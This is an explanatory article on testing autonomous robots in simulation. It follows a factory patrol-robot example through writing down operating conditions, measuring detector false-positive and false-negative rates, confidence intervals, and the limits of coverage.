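# Testing autonomous systems in simulation, using stated operating conditions and measured component error rates

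## The proposal and its patrol robot example

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each one, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a robot vacuum cleaner. Before putting one into service, a developer can test how it will behave by running its control software in a computer model of the place where it will work. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Smart and Hartzog, 2018) proposes that the developer first write down the conditions they expect the machine to meet and measure how often each of its components errs. The simulation then varies those conditions, and its simulated components make mistakes as often as the real ones do.

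Cindy Grimm and William Smart, roboticists at Oregon State University, wrote the five-page paper with Woodrow Hartzog, then a law professor at Northeastern University. Their larger aim was to let developers show that they had made a reasonable effort. Their example is a security robot that patrols a factory and raises an alarm when it finds somebody without a pass.

### Why a few good trials settle little

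Nobody can test the robot in every situation. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) call a robot's space of possible inputs "effectively infinite". In a crude count, eight conditions with only ten values each, such as the intruder's position, posture and speed, the light, and the number and spacing of crates, give 100 million combinations. Testing them all at an hour per patrol would take more than eleven thousand years.

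Engineers who work with steel face the same difficulty in principle but mostly avoid it. If a reinforcing bar holds under a light load and under a heavy one, it will hold under a load in between, so a standard can specify only the limits. Grimm and colleagues point out, however, that an autonomous system's response to a case between two known cases need not lie between its responses to those two.

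The same three researchers, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, give the reason at more length in a law journal article, *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021). They compare a household thermostat with a neural network, the kind of trained model that now does most object recognition. Three parameters are enough to describe the heating system, and a small turn of the dial produces a small surge of heat. A modern network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them what a small change of input will do. The researchers also claim that the effect is unpredictable unless one has seen that exact change before. This is too strong, since a network would be useless if it did not usually treat similar images alike. But nothing guarantees that it always will, which is all the 2018 paper claims.

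To illustrate this gap, Smart and colleagues imagine a developer who collected all the patrol robot's test data on moonless Friday nights, when few people were about. A human guard would cope with a full moon on a Monday, but the robot might not, because moonlight changes the colours in its images and several people close together can confuse its person detector.

The argument also applies to simulation. If good behaviour in two cases proves nothing about a third, then a million simulated cases still leave gaps between them. Simulation can make the gaps much narrower than real trials can, but this is reassuring only if we assume that the software behaves fairly regularly across small changes in conditions.

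### Who specifies what

Grimm and colleagues divide the people involved into three roles. End-users need a job done and know their own trade rather than robotics; in this example, they are the factory's security staff. Developers build the sensors and algorithms, often without knowing how they will be used. The procurer works between the two, turning the end-users' needs into a design that existing components can meet. Grimm and colleagues concentrate on the exchange between procurer and developer because they consider the methods for finding out what end-users need well studied.

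The procurer's specification has four elements: a vocabulary, relations, assumptions and scenarios. The vocabulary consists of nouns for the things the robot must recognise or handle, verbs for actions, and modifiers for relevant attributes, such as a person's posture or the lighting. Relations combine these terms, for instance to state that the robot confronts a person after detecting one. Assumptions set limits on both, such as how large a box may be or how often an event is likely to occur. Each scenario describes an end-to-end task in a stated environment, with a measure of success.

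In return, the developer must state which sensor or motor each noun and verb corresponds to. By the paper's own account, much of its originality is in this requirement, since it describes the rest as good practice borrowed from software engineering. The pairings for the patrol robot are as follows.

| Term | What it amounts to in the machine |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in the line of sight of an infrared camera |
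| Equipment | An obstacle, other than a wall, that a laser scan meets at knee height |
| Security pass | A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, readable within ten feet |
| Detect | The camera or laser registers a new object and does so from several places |
| Patrol | The robot visits every place it can reach, at a set area per hour, with little backtracking |
| Confront | The robot moves to within three feet of the person and asks for a pass |
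| Verify pass | The reader picks up a tag that it knows |
| Raise alarm | The robot sends a wireless signal |

The claims in the right-hand column are more modest than those in the left. The robot's sensor detects warm shapes, not specifically people, and if the developer says so, the procurer can ask how it handles warm machinery and crouching thieves. The paper's own example is about laser sensors, which do badly with tall, thin objects and in bright daylight. Once the procurer knows this, the factory can agree to keep such objects in containers and to keep full sunlight out, or the developer can add a vertical laser scanner.

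### What the robot has to do

The robot patrols constantly. When it detects a person, it confronts them and checks for a pass, and if the check fails, it raises the alarm. Writing this logic down reveals that the robot would keep detecting and confronting the same person forever, so the procurer has to add a verb, "track". Grimm and colleagues use this fault to show the purpose of writing the logic down. Encountering two people at once causes a similar problem, which requires a modifier giving the number of people.

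The assumptions add further conditions. An intruder may crouch to hide or sit in a chair. The human guard visits once an hour and always turns the lights on, which leaves open what the robot should do if he visits twice in an hour or leaves the lights off. The procurer may also assume that the robot can see every part of the floor. This assumption can itself become a test, which requires the robot to raise an alarm if a large area is hidden from it.

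Two scenarios then define success. In the patrol scenario, the procurer sets limits on the size of the space, the number of corners in its walls, the amount and spacing of the equipment, and how often somebody moves it. The robot must visit every part of the space within a given time, detect new equipment with a given probability, and cause at most one false alarm in every *n* patrols, where the procurer chooses *n*. In the intruder scenario, one person enters, tries to steal an object and leaves, within stated limits on the entrance, the exit, the walking speed and the object's position. The robot succeeds if it detects 80% of intruders, a figure that the procurer might scale to the size of the building.

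Neither criterion is enough alone, because a useless robot could meet it. A robot that raised the alarm every five minutes would catch nearly every thief, and one would never cause a false alarm if its transmitter were broken. The criteria belong to separate scenarios, so the developer has to run both scenarios with the same robot settings to show that one robot can meet both criteria.

The 80% is also a share of intrusions, not a direct measure of the camera's performance. Suppose the person detector misses half the time, and the robot gets three looks at each intruder. If the misses are independent, the robot misses an intruder only when all three looks fail, which happens with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. It therefore detects 87.5% of intruders and passes. If instead half of all intruders crouch behind a crate where no look will reveal them, and the detector finds all the others, it still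 misses half the time, but the robot detects only 50% of intruders and fails. The basic reason for testing the whole robot as well as its parts is that the same component error rate can lead to either result.

### The tests and their names

Grimm and colleagues use "unit test" to mean a test of one component alone, which here is one noun or verb in the vocabulary. The developer might show the person detector a set of infrared images, some with people in them, and count its mistakes. In ordinary software, a component must give the right answer every time to pass a unit test, but here it may pass if its errors stay within agreed bounds. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this stretches the formal definition.

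A component can make two kinds of mistakes. A false negative occurs when the component misses something that is present, such as when the detector overlooks a crouching man. The detector's false negative rate is the share of cases with a person present in which it misses the person. A false positive occurs when the component reports something that is absent, such as when the detector reports a person but there is only a warm motor. The detector's false positive rate is the share of cases with nobody present in which it reports a person.

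A false alarm is an error by the whole robot, whereas false positives and false negatives are errors by its components. A false positive from the camera can cause a false alarm if the robot confronts a motor it has mistaken for a person, because the motor has no pass to show. A false negative from the RFID reader can also cause one, because the robot raises the alarm on a guard if the reader misses the guard's tag.

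The relations in the specification need behavioural tests. At first, the developer can leave out the sensors, feed the software the events "person detected" and "no valid pass", and check that an alarm follows. A longer series of tests checks for actions that should not happen, such as an alarm after a valid pass.

Grimm and colleagues use "integration test" to mean a test of the whole system's behaviour, so a complete run of the intruder scenario would count as one. Current usage is narrower. Chur and colleagues reserve the term for tests of whether components work together, such as whether the robot's navigation responds properly to its obstacle detector's output, and call a test of the complete robot an end-to-end test. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that the change broke nothing. If the developer installs a new person detector, the developer has to rerun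 the old patrol and intruder scenarios, even though the navigation has not changed.

When the robot fails, Grimm and colleagues want the developer to be able to identify the level of the failure. If the camera mistakes a crouching man for a crate, the failure is syntactic. If the robot confronts one person endlessly, the failure is semantic, because the written rules did not capture what people meant. Forgetting to test under a full moon is a testing failure, and not telling the factory that sunlight blinds the laser is a warning failure. Each new failure leads to a new test or a corrected specification, and the authors hope the accumulated tests will eventually serve as an industry standard.

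### The claim about simulation

Grimm and colleagues discuss simulation in two sentences. They say the developer can "largely" run the scenarios in simulation, using the stated variations in the environment and the false positive and false negative rates from the unit tests. They concede that this is "not ideal" but hold that "testing with uniform coverage of expected conditions is better than nothing". Uniform coverage means spreading the runs evenly over the expected ranges, however rare or common each condition is in practice.

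Simulation here means running a model through time. NASA (2024), in its standard for models and simulations, defines a model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process, and calls the thing represented the real-world system. For the patrol robot, the real-world system is the factory with its walls, crates, guard and thief, and the robot's body and sensors. The simulation can use the real control software, which receives simulated sensor readings and drives a simulated robot.

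Smart and colleagues suggest letting a robot follow a human guard for a few nights and record its sensor readings, while the guard presses a button whenever they meet someone the robot should approach. The developer can later replay the recordings to the software and check whether it picks out the same people. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the software's decisions don't affect what it senses afterwards. If the software would have turned left where the guard turned right, the recording still shows what lay to the right. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving software, concludes that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or the ability to recover from a mistake.

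In a closed-loop simulation, a robot that turns left sees what is on the left. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), explains why open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same software. An open-loop test scores the software in situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that its own decisions led to. Recordings are enough for a unit test of the person detector but not for testing the 80% criterion, because whether the robot finds the thief depends on where it drives.

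*DriveE2E* (2025) is a partly interactive test environment for driving software. The car under test receives simulated sensor data, but the other road users follow recorded paths and never react to the car. A thief simulated this way would not react to an approaching robot, so the test could show whether the robot notices him but not whether he can dodge it.

Spelled out, the two sentences of Grimm and colleagues contain a procedure of five steps:

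1. The procurer and developer state the conditions that the robot should expect, as ranges.
2. The developer measures how often each component errs.
3. The developer builds a simulation whose components err at those rates.
4. The developer runs the scenarios many times, with conditions spread over the stated ranges.
5. The developer judges the results against the success criteria, here the 80% detection rate and the limit on false alarms.

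The paper only sketches this procedure and reports no experiment. It includes no simulated factory, no measured error rate for the camera or the RFID reader, and no patrol by a real robot to compare with a simulated one. "Better than nothing" is therefore a modest opinion supported by argument. Three years later, Smart and colleagues still listed among their open questions how to validate a simulator's results and make sure they carry over to the real world. They wrote that without good answers, we are really just putting the problem off.

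## Writing down the conditions the system should expect

The procedure starts from a request that is too vague to test. Suppose the factory's security staff want a robot that will "tell us if anyone breaks in at night". The procurer can examine each phrase in turn. "Anyone" might be walking, running or crouching, alone or with others. "Breaks in" depends on which doors a thief could use. "At night" includes times when the factory is lit, because the guard turns the lights on when he visits, and in June the sun is up before the morning shift arrives. The procurer then writes each answer as a condition with a range of numbers or a list of values, because a simulation can't vary it otherwise.

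The list for the patrol robot might look like this. Grimm and colleagues name the conditions but give almost no figures, so all the numbers in the right-hand column and the choice of entrances are illustrative.

| Condition | What Grimm and colleagues specify | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Limits, no figures | 500 to 2,000 m² |
| Corners in the walls | A limit, no figure | 4 to 20 |
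| Type of equipment | Boxes, tables or benches, forklifts | The same, 0.5 to 2.5 m tall |
| Pieces of equipment | A range, no figures | 5 to 40 |
| Gap between pieces | A minimum and maximum, no figures | 1 to 5 m |
| Lighting | Dim, or lights on | 1 to 500 lux (a well-lit office has about 500) |
| Person's pose | Upright, prone or sitting; later also crouching | The same four |
| Person's speed | Limits, no figures | 0 to 3 m/s |
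| Points of entry | Limits, no figures | Two doors and a loading bay |
| Guard's visits | Once an hour | 0 to 3 an hour |

It is easy to leave values out of such a list. The three poses in Grimm and colleagues' vocabulary don't include crouching, though they mention a crouching thief later, when they discuss assumptions. Their two lighting values don't include bright daylight, though they say the laser fails in it. A developer who tested only the values in the vocabulary would miss both conditions.

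### Negotiating the ranges

The laser's difficulty with tall thin objects and bright daylight shows how the procurer and developer can agree on a range of operating conditions. The procurer can narrow the assumptions by removing ladders and poles from the list of expected objects and excluding full sunlight, which sets the upper limit of the lighting range. Tables would then also need drapes or a backing, because a scan at knee height would otherwise detect little except their legs. If the developer adds a vertical scanner instead, ladders and poles can stay on the list.

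The choice between a new scanner and narrower assumptions affects what the tests can show. If the developer chooses a new scanner, the simulated factory will contain ladders, and the developer has to measure how often the scanner misses them. If the developer instead assumes there are no ladders, the simulated factory will contain none, and the real factory has to keep them out of the way. The tests then can't show what happens when a painter leaves one out. For daylight, Grimm and colleagues suggest a test that flags light levels at which the laser will fail. A similar warning for ladders is harder to build, because the sensor that should detect the ladder is the one that misses it.

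Correcting the robot's logic can also add conditions to the list. Once the procurer has added "track", the robot must determine whether the person who comes out from behind a crate is the same one who walked behind it. Its success will depend on how long the person is out of sight and how many other people are nearby, so both are added to the list.

### How driving standards describe conditions

Engineers of automated vehicles call the written conditions the operational design domain. These are the circumstances in which the developer has designed the system to work, such as certain types of road, weather and traffic. The International Organization for Standardization published the international standard for describing them, ISO 34503, in August 2023, and that first edition is still current (ISO, 2023). The standard grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883, whose categories Khastgir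 (2020) set out in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. The latest version of the British document, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

Both standards group conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, illumination and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. In the factory, the walls and crates are scenery, the lighting is an environmental condition, and the guard and the thief are dynamic elements. A parked forklift is probably a dynamic element too, since Khastgir counts parked vehicles as traffic.

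Most of the work is attaching units to everyday words. Khastgir suggests, for example, that "heavy rain" should mean 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour. He also requires the developer to state the period and area over which rainfall is averaged, because a much heavier burst may fall where the car is. Daytime means above 2,000 lux, night means below 1 lux, and everything in between is a single category of low light. The patrol robot's whole lighting range would fall into that one category, so a factory needs finer divisions than a road.

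In an example from the 2020 specification, the organisers of an automated vehicle trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London described their conditions twice, as a checklist and in sentences. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but gives no figure for "small". The sentences allow both without any limit on depth, so two testers working from different versions could run different tests.

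A list also needs a rule for what it doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, proposes that any unmentioned attribute is outside the domain, but that including an attribute also includes all its subcategories. If the patrol robot's list included "equipment" without naming types, ladders would be inside the domain, and if it never mentioned animals, cats would be outside. This settles who is responsible when the robot mishandles a ladder, but the robot may still encounter a cat. Precise rules also let software read the list. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) builds on the ISO categories so that a program can check whether a scenario is within the domain and generate test cases that are within it.

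### Conditions that depend on each other

In Khastgir's example, an automated car might have a top speed of 70 miles an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. A checklist with one line for speed and another for rain can't record that the top speed depends on the weather, so he also shows how to write the conditions as sentences with exceptions.

Dependence matters even more when a simulation draws its conditions at random. Suppose that, under the specification, the guard is in the factory 10% of the time and always turns the lights on when he arrives and off when he leaves. The lights are then also on 10% of the time. If the simulation draws the guard's presence and the lighting independently, he will be in the dark in 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9) and the lights will be on without him in another 9%, so 18% of the simulated cases will contradict the specification.

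The textbook remedy is a table giving the probability of each value for every combination of the conditions it depends on. If the lighting depends on the season (4 values), the hour (24), the cloud cover (3) and the guard (2), its table has 576 rows. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers such tables impossible to maintain for a realistic domain; his example is obstacle detection for driverless trains. In his method, the person describing the domain states only how often each value occurs overall and adds short rules for the dependencies, some strict and others only tendencies. An algorithm then computes a full set of probabilities that fits the frequencies and the rules.

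The developer should remove combinations that can't occur, because they would only waste simulated patrols. For example, forty crates, each a metre wide and five metres from its neighbours, need roughly 1,000 m² of floor, so they won't fit into a 500 m² factory. Rare combinations should stay on the list, even if the procurer doesn't expect to see them. A guard could be in the dark if a fuse blows, for instance, and Grimm and colleagues want the specification to define what the robot does then.

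Testers can easily confuse conditions that cannot occur with conditions they forgot to test. *Towards a Human-Centred Approach in Modelling and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example in which two robots can each stand in one of three positions, and a tester forgets to write any test with the third. The software reports that some pairs of positions are untested. It then prompts the tester either to declare that the robots always stand in the same position, which removes the mixed pairs from the requirement, or to add the missing test. Only someone who knows the robots can tell which answer is correct, and a tester in a hurry can silence the warning by ruling out pairs that can in fact occur.

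### Where a range should end

ISO distinguishes the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for, from the target operational domain, the conditions where it will work. The two may differ. The patrol robot's lighting range stops at 500 lux because of its laser, but a factory with skylights may be several times brighter on a summer morning. For vehicles, ISO calls for a fallback manoeuvre in such cases, and the robot could similarly stop and call the guard. ISO also calls for tests at the boundary and beyond it. In a test at 2,000 lux, the patrol robot would therefore pass if it called the guard, whether or not it could still find a thief.

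Developers have an incentive to set narrow ranges, since a robot that only has to detect people moving at up to 1 m/s will pass more easily than one that must also detect runners. It is safer to start with the conditions in the place where the robot will work and make the developer justify each exclusion. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) offers a more principled way to choose conditions and adjust their limits. The method starts from a hazard and traces its causes with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce it. To set the lighting limit, the developer would ask at what brightness the laser starts to miss enough equipment to cause a collision.

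Once the robot is at work, the procurer can use its logs to correct these guesses. Khastgir expects developers to widen the domain gradually, adding conditions and extending ranges as the system matures. If the robot records 3,000 lux every clear morning in June, the procurer must either extend the range or have blinds fitted. The logs can also reveal faulty assumptions about frequency, and Wiesbrock suggests using standard correlation tests to check whether the stated dependencies hold.

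But the robot can log the speeds only of people it detects. If it misses a sprinting thief, the remaining records will make the assumed speed limit look higher than it needs to be. The factory needs other evidence, such as door sensor data and missing stock, to find out what the robot missed.

### How much of the list the tests cover

ISO requires developers to compare their set of test scenarios with the operational design domain but leaves them to find a suitable measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) considers existing coverage measures badly inadequate for autonomous systems and is developing tools that count combinations of conditions.

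*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines this combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a test set. With two lighting levels, four poses and three points of entry, there are 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 26 pairs to cover for *t* = 2, and twelve well-chosen patrols can include them all. Those twelve patrols cover only half of the 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations of all three conditions. If the robot fails only when somebody crouches by the loading bay in dim light, a test set with 100% pairwise coverage can miss the failure.

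The count also requires the developer to divide continuous conditions into bands. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a band. He admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, because it requires knowing beforehand where failures occur. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing driving software, uses dispersion, a measure that works directly on continuous ranges. Dispersion is roughly the size of the largest region of the input space that contains no test. If a developer tests walking speeds of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 m/s, the largest gap is from 1.5 to 3, and another test at about 2.25 would halve it.

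### Conditions that nobody listed

These measures can't detect a condition missing from the list. If the procurer never thought of moonlight, a test set could include every listed combination and the robot could still encounter moonlight for the first time in service. This is the main limit of the procedure, because a simulation never varies a condition that nobody wrote down. ISO acknowledges that in practice no operational design domain will cover everything that occurs in the target domain. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, and often too broad or too narrow.

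An unlisted condition can also vary in the tests without anybody noticing its effect. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Nobody will think to separate the results by skin colour unless it is on the list of conditions.

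An easy way to find gaps in a table of operating conditions is to compare it with a list written for another machine. The ISO standard has an entry for connectivity, but the patrol robot's table has none, even though the robot raises its alarm by wireless signal. If the robot found a thief in a corner without reception, the alarm would not get through.

Hazard analysis can find the same gap by reasoning. The Department of Defense recommends system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts take each action of the system and ask how it could cause harm if it is done wrongly, late or not at all. An analyst who asks why an alarm might not arrive will soon consider the radio link. The analysis depends on the analysts' imagination, but giving them specific questions is better than asking them to think of everything that could go wrong.

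Language models can propose further candidate conditions. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) give one model a description of the system, its requirements and its environment, and ask for unusual situations. A second model criticises each proposal, a simulator runs the revised version, and the scores determine whether the first model varies that proposal or tries something new. The researchers then group the results to identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness. They report that this method finds more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods.

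Their scenarios, however, mostly arrange obstacles, waypoints and goals, so the search is better suited to finding awkward layouts of familiar things than to finding unfamiliar ones. A model's proposals might well include moonlight through a skylight, but if the simulated camera doesn't register colour, the robot will pass the test and the proposal will look worthless. A person should therefore read the proposals before the simulator scores them, and check whether the simulation includes what would make each one dangerous.

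## Measuring how often each component errs

After writing down the operating conditions, the developer must measure how often each component errs in them, because the simulation will reproduce those error rates. The person detector needs the most work, but the same method also works for the RFID reader and the laser scanner.

The developer has to measure these rates by running the detector on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes, because the detector doesn't supply them. It usually gives a confidence score for each person it reports, but no score for anyone it misses. *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on an inspection robot, notes that the robot's detector scores its detections but doesn't estimate how often it misses an object in view.

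### Recordings with known answers

The developer films the factory with the robot's own infrared camera, at the height where the robot carries it. Some recordings show volunteers walking, sitting and crouching across the stated ranges of distance and light, and others show the factory with nobody in it. An annotator then draws a box around each person in the images. The detector also outputs boxes, each with a confidence score.

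A detector's error rate must be measured on recordings it has not seen before. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, describes precautions for this. The developers trained the system's detector on some simulated pedestrians and tested it on others, and engineers from a separate company led the final test. When the developers divided images between training and validation, they also kept all the frames of each video in the same set. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector could do well on one frame just by having memorised the one before it.

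### What counts as finding a person

The detector's box and the labelled box rarely coincide, so the developer needs a rule for when they are close enough to count as a match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compares eight pedestrian detectors using a common matching procedure. The procedure takes each detector's boxes in order of confidence and matches each box to the labelled person it overlaps most, provided the intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. A box that matches nobody, or a second box on the same person, is a false positive. An unmatched person is a miss, or false negative. The 0.5 threshold is only a convention. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust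 Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) cites a driving benchmark that requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians.

The same detector output can produce different error rates under different rules for counting errors. Suppose a thief stands behind a crate. The label covers his whole body, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, but the detector draws its box around only the top 45 pixels, where his head and shoulders show. The IoU is 0.45, so the procedure records both a false positive and a miss, although the robot has found the thief. The SMIRK tests counted a badly placed box only as a false positive and recorded a miss only when there was no box at all.

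It makes sense to choose the rule according to what the robot does with a detection. The patrol robot mainly needs a direction to drive in, so a box centred somewhere on the person is probably good enough. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) separates "ghost detections", which have nothing to do with any pedestrian, from boxes that are the wrong size or slightly out of place. A ghost could send the patrol robot to confront a motor, whereas a box of the wrong size would still send it to a person. In crowds, a box around a clearly visible person may overlap somebody behind them slightly better, and the usual procedure would then count the visible person as missed. The paper relaxes the rule to avoid this.

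### The two error rates

In an invented example, the developer tests the detector on 1,000 images that show one person each and 5,000 that show nobody. A confusion matrix shows the number of images for each combination of the true answer and the detector's answer.

| | Person present | Nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a person | 980 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) |
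| Detector reports nobody | 20 false negatives (FN) | 4,950 true negatives (TN) |

Each column gives one error rate:

- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP) = 20 / 1,000 = 2%
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 50 / 5,000 = 1%

Most papers on detectors give both recall and precision. Recall is the share of people that the detector finds, here 98%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 980 / 1,030, or about 95%.

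The matrix can have more than two classes. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) defines the entry C(*i*, *j*) as the share of cases of true class *j* that the detector labels as class *i*. For the patrol robot, adding a column for warm machinery would show whether the false positives come mostly from motors.

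True negatives are easy to count when a detector classifies whole images, but not when it draws boxes around people, because an image has no definite number of places without a person. The SMIRK developers therefore set their limit in false positives per image. The denominator of any quoted rate also needs checking. SMIRK's "true positive rate" of 96.0% within 80 metres is a share of all the images, including those without a pedestrian. Within that distance, the detector found 99.8% of the pedestrians.

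The SMIRK requirements, an example of agreed bounds on a detector's errors, allow the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. Suitable bounds for the patrol robot depend on how many chances it gets to detect each intruder, so the procurer may have to revise them after simulated patrols show how errors affect the whole task.

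### How much a thousand cases can show

A detector that misses 20 people in 1,000 has a measured miss rate of 2%, but a test on another 1,000 people would probably give a slightly different count. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate were 3.1%, a test of this size would give 20 or fewer misses only about one time in forty. If the agreed limit is 3%, the developer hasn't yet shown that the detector passes. A test of 2,000 people with 40 misses would narrow the interval to about 1.4% to 2.7%, which would be enough to show that it does.

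A test with no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through 1,000 independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so any rate up to 0.3% remains plausible. The general version is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a miss. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 cases without a miss.

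The developer can also work out the size of the test beforehand. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which introduces a dataset of pedestrians filmed from drones, uses a formula by Guyon and colleagues:

*n* = −ln(α) / (β²*p*)

Here α is the accepted chance of being wrong, and β is the largest acceptable underestimate as a fraction of the true rate *p*. For a 2% miss rate, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the formula gives about 3,750 cases. The simpler version, 100/*p*, gives 5,000.

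### Why frames are not separate cases

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but frames from one video are not. At ten frames a second, a volunteer who is in view for 100 seconds supplies 1,000 images. If the detector mistakes the crouching volunteer for a crate in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

In the SMIRK results, the detector's misses were strongly clustered. Within 80 metres, it missed the pedestrian in 0.17% of the images that contained one. If those misses had been independent, about 0.003% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more (10 × 0.0017²). The measured figure was 0.21%, roughly seventy times as high.

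A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of frames is worth:

effective cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same person. ρ is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if the detector always gets either all of a person's frames right or all of them wrong. If 50 people appear in 20 frames each and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 frames give about as much information as 95 independent frames. If the measured miss rate is 2%, the true rate could then be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

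Since ρ is hard to guess, many researchers resample instead. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, had 1,941 detections but only 682 distinct pedestrians, because they had trained the same detector three times and each version could find the same person. They drew 2,000 random samples of pedestrians, keeping all of a pedestrian's detections together, and used the spread of the recalculated results as the interval. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) also resamples, using whole episodes of video, and notes that the resulting intervals don't account for a detector's systematic errors.

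Resampling fails when the test contains no misses, because every draw also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The developer should then apply the rule of three to the number of people. With 50 volunteers and no misses, the upper limit is about 6%, however many frames each volunteer appears in.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

The developer also has to set the minimum confidence at which the robot acts on a detection. Raising this threshold removes false positives but also discards low-confidence detections of real people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how many more people are missed as a result, using 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. Two of the eight detectors they tested show how much this increase can vary: YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose object detector, and Cascade R-CNN, which was trained specifically on pedestrians.

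| Confidence threshold | Missed by YOLOv12-X | Missed by Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 10.8% |

A score of 0.75 evidently means something different for each detector, so the developer can't reuse one detector's threshold for another. If the factory replaces its detector, someone has to choose the threshold again.

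A threshold chosen on one set of images may not give the same error rate on another. The SMIRK developers chose 0.448 because it kept false positives to 0.1% per image on their development data. On test images that included cones and spheres, shapes absent from the training data, the rate was 0.42%. They had anticipated this and added a second network that rejects unfamiliar-looking images. In the final test, it cut false positives from 0.21% to 0.015% per image, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The increase was acceptable because the miss rate stayed within the system's 7% bound, but it would have exceeded a bound of 3%.

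Research papers often summarise the trade-off between misses and false positives in one number, the log-average miss rate. Feifel and colleagues explain that it averages the miss rate at nine thresholds, chosen so that the detector produces between one false positive per hundred images and one per image. Even at the strictest of these thresholds, a patrol robot that takes ten images a second would get a false report every ten seconds on average. A detector could therefore have the best log-average miss rate and still be a poor choice for the factory, where only much stricter thresholds are usable.

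Badithela and colleagues show that favouring recall isn't always the best policy, although developers of safety-critical systems tend to do so because they consider a miss worse than a false report. Their simulated car must stop if there is a pedestrian on the pavement and must not stop if there isn't, so raising recall at the expense of precision can make it stop more often when there is no pedestrian. The patrol robot must likewise meet a detection target and stay within a limit on false alarms.

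### Why most reports can be false

Suppose the detector has the rates in the confusion matrix above, and one in every thousand images the robot takes at night shows an intruder. In a million images, 1,000 show an intruder, and the detector reports 980 of them. It also reports a person in 1% of the other 999,000, which makes 9,990 false reports. Only 980 of its 10,970 reports, or about 9%, are correct.

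In general, if a share π of the images shows a person, and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The same detector had a precision of 95% in the test, where one image in six showed a person. Badithela and colleagues define precision as *r* / (*r* + *f*), which would give this detector 99%, but their definition matches the formula above only when half of the cases show a person. Precision depends heavily on how common people are in the test set, so the developer shouldn't assume it will be the same in the factory. The simulation should use the two error rates instead, because they don't depend on how common people are.

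Assuming that one image in a thousand shows an intruder also overstates how often intruders appear, which makes the detector's reports look more reliable. At ten images a second, that assumption puts an intruder in view for 100 seconds in about every 28 hours. Even at that frequency, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% before nine reports in ten were correct. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes about 30,000 independent images without a false positive. Images of an empty factory are easy to collect, since the robot can take them on any night when the doors are locked, but many will again be near-copies.

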